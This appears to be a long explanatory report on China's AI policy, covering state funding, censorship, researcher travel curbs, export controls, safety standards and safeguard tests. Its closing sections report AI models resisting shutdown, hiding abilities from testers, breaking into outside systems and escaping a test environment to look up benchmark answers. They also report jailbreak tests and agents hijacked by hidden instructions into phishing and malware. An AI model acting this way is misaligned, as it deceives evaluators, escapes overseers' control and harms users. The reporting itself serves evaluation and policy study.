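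State funds chose weaker companies than private investors did. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced three times as much AI software as the average state-backed one. By the end of 2023, however, the state-backed companies had increased their software output by about 500 percent, a faster increase than at the privately backed ones.

The higher growth rate partly reflects a lower starting point, and the privately backed companies stayed ahead in total output. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 24 grows by 300 percent but adds 18 products to the first company's 10.

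State money also seems to attract private money. Of the companies that received both, 71 percent got the state money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a state fund had picked the company directly, especially if the company had produced little software. The investors may have trusted the officials' judgement, but the economists can't rule out that they wanted a company with government connections. The economists also say it remains unclear whether the returns justify the cost.

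In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang, who interviewed investors in China, describes how much the system wastes. The national funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but they pass their money to local officials, who change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private fund managers are impatient too. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture deals let the investor demand the money back if the company misses a target, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

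Much of the investment is also duplicated. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush "a significant waste of resources". About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years. Wang still considers the approach effective because it worked for electric cars. State support helped create about 500 electric car ventures. Roughly 400 failed, but the survivors learned to build cars cheaply enough to sell worldwide.

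The comparison fits robots well, because they also depend on cheap manufacturing. It fits frontier models less well, because China's lag depends on its few best developers. Adding mediocre models doesn't shorten the lag and may lengthen it by using up scarce chips.

### Public and private money in the two countries

China's government invests far more in young companies than America's does, but American companies spend so much that the US total is still much larger. The state figures in the table come from Wang and the company figures from Chan.

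| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed venture funds, all industries | $1.1 trillion committed by the end of 2024 | About $50 billion in 2025 |
| Latest large state programme for chips | $47.5 billion (2024) | $52.7 billion (2022) |
| AI spending by one large company | Alibaba, about $18 billion a year | Microsoft, about $80 billion in 2025 |

Investors have promised the $1.1 trillion but haven't paid in all of it, and the total includes funds for ordinary infrastructure. The amounts set aside for AI are much smaller. A national AI fund launched in January 2025 has $8.2 billion.

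A larger venture fund followed later that year. Chan puts it at $138 billion, but that is roughly what the government hopes the fund will attract from local governments and private investors over its lifetime. The fund itself has about $14 billion, and it also covers fields such as quantum technology and medicine. Even if all $138 billion arrived in one year and went to AI, it would be about a fifth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

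Private investment in AI shows a similar gap. The American total was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, according to Stanford figures cited in *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025).

Some of China's private investment is state money. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* quotes an investor who says that state-backed contributors supplied 41 percent of the money in yuan venture funds in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2014. Wang puts the state's share of new contributions at 82 percent in 2024. The two probably define state money differently, since a doubling in one year is hard to believe. But both figures suggest that a start-up whose listed shareholders are all private funds may still depend on the state. One reason for the state's large share is that foreign investors have pulled back. They took part in deals worth 55 percent of Chinese venture investment in 2018, but only about 20 percent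 in 2023.

### Electricity and subsidised computing

RAND's *AI Race* (2025) lists rapid growth in energy production for data centres among the things state support can help with. Plentiful electricity is especially useful to China because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and Chan notes that the resulting systems use power less efficiently than American ones. But electricity can't replace missing chips, so for now it probably does little to shorten the lag. It would matter more if Chinese factories began to make many more chips while American data centres had to wait for power.

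Beijing has tried to bring the power and the chips together through a national computing network meant to send heavy computing work to western provinces with cheap renewable energy. But developers proposed more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many of the finished ones have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and investors have scrapped more than 100 projects. *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025) also mentions poorly built data centres. China has thus left many chips idle during a severe shortage, which suggests that local officials were better at getting data centres built than at finding customers for them.

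Cities also pay part of companies' computing bills. According to Lawfare, Hangzhou budgets 250 million yuan a year for this. That would have covered less than six weeks of what Z.ai, a frontier developer, was spending on computing in early 2025, but it could be worth a lot to a start-up that only adapts other companies' models.

Some of these subsidies are meant to help Chinese chipmakers. The Yizhuang development zone in Beijing repays 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it uses foreign ones. A company that spends 10 million yuan therefore pays 6 million for Chinese chips or 7 million for foreign ones, so foreign chips are the better choice only if they do at least 17 percent more work for the same list price. The extra discount should help Huawei in the long run, but it could slow a model developer that switches to worse chips to get it.

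### AI Plus

AI Plus, the national programme to spread AI through the economy, aims to raise productivity. Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental work a person can, according to Chan, although DeepSeek and Alibaba are. The State Council's guideline of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and software agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets would be easy to reach if every new phone with an AI assistant counted. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) also describes a goal of an "intelligent society" by 2035.

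Models on China's public clouds processed 537 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. Little of this growth can be due to the programme, because it happened before the guideline came out, and a price war had cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent. State-funded overcapacity did, however, help cause the price war.

Robotics is a better example of official direction. The industry ministry named humanoid robots as a priority in November 2023, and provinces and cities soon set up funds for them. Within two years, China had more than 150 humanoid robot manufacturers. One of them, Unitree in Hangzhou, quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors and made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Some of this would have happened anyway, since American companies were also rushing into robotics.

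None of this is likely to shorten China's lag in frontier models soon. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that China's approach rests on the theory that industry-specific models will pay off sooner than frontier models. If the theory is right, China could fall further behind on the ECI and still get more economic value from AI. AI Plus could help frontier developers indirectly by bringing them paying customers, but low prices limit the revenue.

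### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The strongest evidence against planning is that officials didn't pick China's two best-known developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Singer and Sheehan, the planners who drew up Beijing's early AI policy thought of AI mainly as computer vision and speech recognition, and did not yet see the potential of generative AI. A hedge fund's profits funded DeepSeek, which released R1 seventeen months before it took any outside money. Moonshot's big early backer was Alibaba. MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that the state concentrates its support on lower layers of the industry such as chips, so model developers mostly had to find their own funding.

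Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) view the state more favourably in *Full Stack*, a RAND study of Chinese AI policy. They attribute most of the industry's growth to private companies, but they think public support for research, talent, computing and applications has made those companies more competitive. They also find waste, including inefficient distribution of AI chips. They expect China to remain at least a close second to the United States because it has both market competition and state investment. Their forecast has held up so far, but it probably would have even if the state had contributed much less.

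Private developers rely on public institutions. Local governments fund research centres such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which does basic research and trains people whom companies later hire. This work helps developers, but it is a stronger argument for funding science, which the United States also does, than for having the state choose industries or companies.

State investors did arrive later, in DeepSeek's first funding round in June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share of the money himself. He had also repeatedly told investors that he would keep pursuing AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), so he had not adopted the government's priorities in return for its money.

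The second round, later that year, raised nearly $16 billion and brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Registration records described by Yicai Global show that an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, invested about as much as China Mobile. Together they own less than 3 percent of DeepSeek. Other investors with state ties add to that share, but the two largest contributors were Tencent and CATL.

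None of this money can explain R1, because R1 came first. In the guidance fund study, the state usually invested before private investors did, but it invested in DeepSeek only after the company was famous. But state money may have helped pay for Moonshot's Kimi K3, since government bodies indirectly held 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Chinese company by 2026.

DeepSeek's early years show that a Chinese company could get within a few months of the frontier without state planning or state money. That may no longer be possible. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two rounds, far more than most hedge funds could provide, and foreign investors can no longer provide the rest. The next Chinese start-up to attempt a frontier model will probably need state money much earlier than DeepSeek did.

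## Does state control slow Chinese AI?

State control has probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Most of the harms that researchers have documented either seem small compared with the shortage of chips and money or affect work other than frontier models. Some of the newest controls, such as limits on where AI researchers can travel, could do more harm.

The general argument against central direction long predates AI. An inventor with a strange idea needs only one backer, and one of hundreds of private investors may say yes. When officials decide, one refusal can end the project, and officials who would be blamed for a failure have good reason to refuse. It is safer for them to fund what has already worked abroad. Money then goes to whatever the current plan names, even if it is already oversupplied.

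Local officials also have reasons to hide bad news, because central leaders, who can't inspect everything, judge them partly by economic statistics. *Juking the Stats* looked for signs of manipulation by comparing Chinese provinces' reported economic output with their electricity production, which is less politically sensitive. The two matched less well in years when the local leadership changed.

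This argument fits China's half-empty data centres well, but it fits frontier models less well because foreign testers and customers try a new model within days and publish what they find. The government also listens to more people than the label "top-down" suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers helped shape China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

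### What censorship costs developers

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values". A company must register a model before launch and pass a security assessment. The internet regulator later audits how the model answers political questions. During a campaign in 2025, the start-up BaiChuan stopped using some data sources and adopted stricter rules for collecting text from the web.

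Waiting for approval can delay a product's release by months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August. The wait held back the product more than the research, since Baidu could keep training models in the meantime.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They tested DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and the others in 2023.

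When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM, an early Z.ai model, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

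Gaps in the training text, rather than the rules, could explain some of the refusals. But in that case a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, and the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 milder questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. The rules seem the most likely cause of the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it.

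Refusing politically sensitive questions, such as those about Liu Xiaobo, doesn't lower a model's score in mathematics or programming. DeepSeek refused more than a third of these questions in the same year that R1 came within three to four months of the frontier. In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer the questions it had avoided, and found that its mathematics and reasoning scores stayed about the same. If censorship had badly damaged R1's general ability, removing it might have raised those scores.

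However, censorship can make products worse in unexpected ways. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A company choosing a model for customer service might reasonably worry about what else the model won't discuss.

### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship could also harm a model by removing text before the model can learn from it. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censorship and propaganda make a country's text more uniform, and that this uniformity carries over into AI trained on it.

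Yang and Roberts had already demonstrated the effect with two Chinese-language encyclopedias in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). The government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since 2015. Its main substitute, Baidu Baike, reviews every edit before publication and has no entry for the June 4th Incident, the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. Yang and Roberts used software trained on each encyclopedia to represent words as lists of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. They could then check whether, for example, "democracy" was closer to "stability" or to "chaos". The results for democracy, freedom and elections differed greatly between the two encyclopedias. Programs built on the two sets of word lists also differed in whether they rated headlines on these subjects as positive or negative.

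But a model can be biased about elections and still be good at other things. Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, and word embeddings trained on it did better on some language tasks than those trained on Wikipedia. The larger amount of text may matter more for general ability than the subjects missing from it.

Censorship does seem to make the AI used for censorship less capable. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of an experiment by Eddie Yang. He found that censorship software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, because people who hide their opinions leave the software little to learn from. Accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people say what they really think. More data didn't easily solve the problem, though text from free countries helped.

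The data problem can't explain much of China's lag in frontier models, because American developers use the same Chinese text. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so anyone who wants a lot of Chinese writing has to get most of it from there. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that China's control of its media affects American models too. According to the study's figures, reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), GPT-4o's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 84 percent of the time, and Claude Opus's were 88 percent of the time. Both models were among the best in the world when they came out. Chinese developers can also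 train on English text and on code, which censors have little reason to touch.

### Research under political leaders

Political control could also steer scientists towards safe or fashionable subjects. *Power and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2022) tested this by following academics at 109 leading Chinese universities from 1990 to 2019. It used software to measure how similar each academic's papers were to those of the department's leaders, before and after a new leader arrived.

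Academics began shifting their research towards a new leader's subjects almost immediately, and the shift lasted at least four years. Their work's similarity to the leader's rose by 81 percent of the normal similarity between two colleagues who had never written a paper together. The Communist Party's representatives in departments had more influence than the department chairs, even though few of the representatives were leading academics. In Singapore, where universities follow British and American models, new leaders had no such effect.

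Research quality also changed. When a leader with fewer publications than the median replaced one with more, citations to the academics' later papers fell by 19.7 percent. The opposite change raised citations by 7.6 percent. The papers closest to the new leader's interests accounted for all of the effect, so it probably came from academics changing subjects to please the leader.

The study covers only the social sciences, where politics is hardest to avoid. Its results suggest that leaders may have less influence in fields with less ideological disagreement, which should include computer science. It also compares good leaders with bad ones, so it can't show how much better Chinese research would be if leaders had less power. *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia*, a study of economics deans, found another distortion. Deans published 0.7 more articles a year after their appointment,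 and the entire increase came from work with colleagues at their own university. The effect was smaller at top universities, where developers recruit much of their staff.

Acemoglu and colleagues mentioned AI as a field in which China had produced few breakthroughs despite heavy government interest. DeepSeek's success has made AI a poor example. But its researchers worked for a hedge fund manager, so their success is weak evidence of whether political pressure holds back universities.

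### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

After stopping Ant Group's stock market listing in November 2020, the government punished much of the consumer internet industry. It fined Alibaba, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and fined the taxi app Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws. Alibaba's shares lost roughly four-fifths of their value in the two years to October 2022, although rising interest rates were also hurting technology shares elsewhere.

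The economists Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu tried to isolate how China's February 2021 antitrust guidelines for online platforms affected new companies. They compared industries that depend on these platforms with other industries. Venture investment and the number of new companies both fell in the platform industries. Foreign investors' retreat from Chinese start-ups is weaker evidence of the effect of state control, because American restrictions and a slowing economy also discouraged them.

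The damage to frontier AI is harder to find. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, soon after the crackdown ended. The crackdown may even have helped them by making consumer apps less attractive to engineers and investors. But Alibaba, which had more money for AI than almost any other Chinese company, spent the two years before ChatGPT dealing with regulators. Chinese models might have been closer to the frontier in 2023 if Alibaba had spent those years differently.

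### Travel, chips and exports

Beijing now treats leading AI engineers as strategic assets. Since early 2026, it has restricted foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September, officials told some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. One cause was Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI start-up Manus, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

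Broader travel rules took effect on 15 September. According to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the government can now stop people from leaving the country if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

The limits may keep some knowledge in China, but the country could also lose people because of them. Engineers with international ambitions may leave early in their careers, before officials take an interest in them, and Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to come home. Yang Zhilin worked at Google and Meta before he founded Moonshot. Someone considering the same move today would have to accept that they might not be able to leave China again. It is too early for these effects to appear in data on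 migration or models.

The pressure to buy Chinese chips slows developers more directly. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. Nvidia's H200 does eight-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 and has much better software. A developer that gives up H200s therefore needs roughly twice as many processors for the same work, plus engineers to adapt its code. DeepSeek lost time when it failed to train R2 on Ascend chips.

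Beijing is accepting that drawback in return for a stronger chip industry. Huawei needs customers to pay for new factories and find faults in its software, and few would choose its chips if they could buy Nvidia's freely. The policy makes more sense if Washington is likely to cut off supply again, as it did with the H20. For now, though, the policy worsens the chip shortage for the companies trying to catch up.

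On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could face restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-Him, Associated Press, 2026).

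The exceptions would leave much of the current business unaffected. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models deployed overseas but not foreign customers who use a model through a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). It is less clear whether this exemption would cover the first release of a new model, whose weights aren't yet public. If developers had to wait for official permission, they could lose foreign users to a rival that published first.

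China's commerce ministry says the export controls will prevent misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure with AI-written malicious code. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who also wanted to stop core technologies from leaking abroad. The draft list was open for public comment until 15 November, and the final version could still be milder, as it was for the 2023 rules on generative AI.

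### Is China bad at spreading technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most comparisons of national power pay too much attention to inventions. In his account, a technology such as electricity or computing makes a country richer only as thousands of ordinary firms learn to use it, which can take decades. Their learning depends partly on having many competent engineers and close links between universities and industry. A country can therefore have a few leading laboratories and still fall behind economically, as he argues the Soviet Union did after the Second World War.

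Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technology than at innovating. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators. If he is right, forecasts based on China's best models overstate how much the country will gain from AI.

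Evidence from 2025 on how widely AI is used in China is mixed. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June, about 37 percent of the population and twice as many as six months earlier. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of the year was much lower, at about 16 percent of working-age people, compared with 28 percent in the United States. Microsoft adjusts data from its own products to make its estimates, so they are probably less reliable for China. The registry's figure includes people who have only tried a chatbot. Neither figure measures how much companies rely on AI. The small revenues of Chinese AI firms suggest that companies may not rely on it much, though low prices are part of the reason revenues are small.

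Ding's claim looks weakest for factories. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China has also adopted electric cars and mobile payments very quickly. The deficit may exist in business software, which many Chinese companies have been slow to buy, but not in manufacturing. If so, AI could spread faster through Chinese factories than through offices.

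### China and the democracies

A country's form of government alone predicts very little about how advanced its AI is. China trails the United States in frontier models but leads every other democracy. The European Union's economy is about the same size as China's, and its companies can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its developers are behind China's best. India's developers are behind them too, though India is a democracy with as many people as China. Autocracy isn't an advantage in itself either, since Russia has no model near the frontier.

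The table compares some other possible causes. The researcher figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at who wrote the top fifth of papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Epoch AI estimated the compute.

| Share of the world total | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2024 | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
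| Top AI researchers, by country of first degree | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| Top AI researchers, by country of work | 42% | 28% | 30% |

The other countries together have more output and compute than China, and slightly more researchers working there, but these are spread across dozens of governments and markets. China has one government and one market, with a single main language and enough customers to support several large developers. Market size therefore helps explain why China is ahead of France or South Korea. It can't be enough alone, or India would be much closer.

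Capital explains America's lead over China better than it explains China's position relative to Europe. American private investment in AI is far larger than China's, but China's was only about twice Britain's in 2024. The comparison with Britain leaves out what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend from their own profits, and no British technology company has profits on that scale. Access to chips also helps to explain why America leads China, but European developers can get good chips more easily than DeepSeek can, and they are not ahead of it.

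Talent is probably China's main advantage over democracies other than the United States. Nearly half of the top AI researchers in MacroPolo's sample took their first degree in China, and the share of all top researchers in the sample who work there rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022. The state deserves some of the credit, because it pays for the universities.

State control may still slow Chinese AI, since a freer China with the same people and market might have done better. But China's lag is shorter than its shortages of chips and money would lead us to expect. If state control were also a heavy burden, something else would have to be making up for it, and distillation could be making up for at least part of it.

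The newest travel controls could weaken China's advantage in talent. Many of China's best graduates already work abroad. Students aren't on the travel lists yet, so those who want an international career have a reason to leave before officials add them.

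## Does central control prevent misuse by private users?

Central control can stop misuse of AI services that run on a company's own servers, and China can act against those services quickly. But China's binding rules mainly cover political speech, and they lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, as most leading Chinese developers do.

### The case for control

A government that licenses AI services can keep dangerous ones off the market. If it knows who the users are, it can find the person behind a scam, and if it can order shutdowns, it can stop a service without first winning a court case. In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. The biggest developers began switching off their AI characters before the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает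 контроль над ИИ* (2026). An American regulator that issued similar rules would probably have spent those three months defending them in court.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for preventive control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom thinks was luck.

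Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, nobody can make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Threats of punishment don't deter such people, so police would have to catch them before they acted.

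Catching them all would be extremely hard. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean about 1,400 people in China. If the police catch each of them with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all of them is

p¹⁴⁰⁰

If the police had a 99.9 percent chance of catching each plotter, they would have only about a 25 percent chance of catching them all. To have a 99 percent chance of catching them all, the police could miss no more than about one plotter in 140,000. Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers step in.

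Critics doubt the premises of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. A commenter in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom's claim is more cautious than readers often assume. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, accepts that surveillance could protect despots, and does not judge whether surveillance would be worth it overall.

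Today's AI models don't seem to be black balls, so the argument gives little support to watching everyone now and more to narrower measures. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Closed AI models already work much like this, because customers send requests to a company that can refuse them. Publishing a model's weights is more like giving everyone the machine, because people can then run the model without going through the company.

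### A chatbot's path through the Chinese rules

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must first pass a security assessment and register the model. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what the company should check.

The checks begin with the training data. The company samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what it collects. People must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of those must be clean.

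Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions designed to draw out bad answers, and updates them monthly. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, updated weekly. The questions must cover 31 types of risk in five groups, and the table shows the minimum for each group.

| Group of risks | Types | Test questions | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
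| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 140 | none |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | none |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions and 2,500 keywords, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining questions and keywords. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be free of all 31 risks.

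In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. DeepSeek's refusal of 36 percent of Pan and Xu's questions doesn't necessarily break this rule, because many of those questions were about subjects the government censors.

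After launch, the company has to watch what users type, and it suspends access for anyone who repeatedly enters illegal content. Providers of deepfake tools also have to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number, which in China is tied to an identity card. AI-generated images and videos must carry labels. If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can order it to fix the problem or suspend the service.

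Labelling has been a main target of enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator punished apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for breaking the labelling rules. ByteDance owns both, so the regulator is willing to act against a large company.

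The standard's translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear whether its stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so often.

### Political speech, fraud and weapons

The first group in the table begins with inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image, and separatism, and also includes promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. None of the 31 types explicitly covers fraud, hacking, weapons or loss of control over AI. A catch-all type for "other content prohibited by laws" could include fraud or bomb-making, but a company could meet the minimums without asking its model any questions about either.

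The pass mark also applies to all subjects combined. If a company did devote 50 of its 2,000 questions to weapons, and the model gave a dangerous answer to every one, its expected score would fall by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that did well on everything else would still pass. A 90 percent pass mark is far too lenient for instructions that could kill people, though it makes sense for offensive remarks, where one more does little harm.

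Real-name accounts and labels do more to prevent fraud. A scammer who clones a voice takes a bigger risk if his account is tied to his real name, and a video labelled as AI-generated is less likely to fool the victim. But a criminal can avoid both by using software that doesn't check identities or add labels.

Chinese experts have paid much more attention to weapons and loss of control in a series of nonbinding national frameworks. The first, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

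The second framework, in September 2025, went much further. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), its drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. They also wanted AI systems to have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) lists more routine measures, such as logging and watermarks.

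Sheehan and Singer think the main audience was Chinese regulators and companies, because the earlier framework had quickly led to technical standards. They still expect control of political content to remain the main purpose of China's binding rules.

TC260, the standards committee behind the series, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework has new sections on AI agents and robots. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had similarly escaped a British test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

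This framework isn't binding either, but regulators can use it as a yardstick, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Two other developments in 2026 may have more immediate effects. In May, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. The Supreme People's Court also issued an opinion on who pays when AI causes harm. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026), the provider of a generative AI program is liable only if it was at fault, but must take more care the more independently the program acts.

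China still has no general AI law. A foreign ministry official said in August that the government was speeding up research on one.

### How well do the safeguards work?

Central control does not seem to have made Chinese models better than American ones at refusing dangerous requests. In September 2025, CAISI tested models using a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

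CAISI also tested AI agents in a simulation by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The gap between 94 percent and 8 percent is too large to blame on small choices in the test, even though CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. The timing is a better defence of the Chinese rules, since the national standard took effect a month after CAISI published its results. But the standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024, and DeepSeek helped draft it, so the company had known for some time what the regulator wanted. The regulator's tests also weren't mainly about hacking or weapons.

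The results may also be a poor guide to what people in China can get from DeepSeek's app, where the company has to add its own filters and monitoring. But those protections don't come with the weights, so the tests are still relevant to anyone who downloads the model.

Tests in 2026 found similar weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's safeguards against hacking were easy to overcome, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. In July, AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. This showed that the safeguards of its developer, Moonshot, were inadequate for a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended company network. The test can't be used to compare Chinese and American safeguards, because the American models had some of theirs switched off.

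According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights anyway (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). The Chinese government didn't stop the release, though it presumably could have.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

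Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it in October, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

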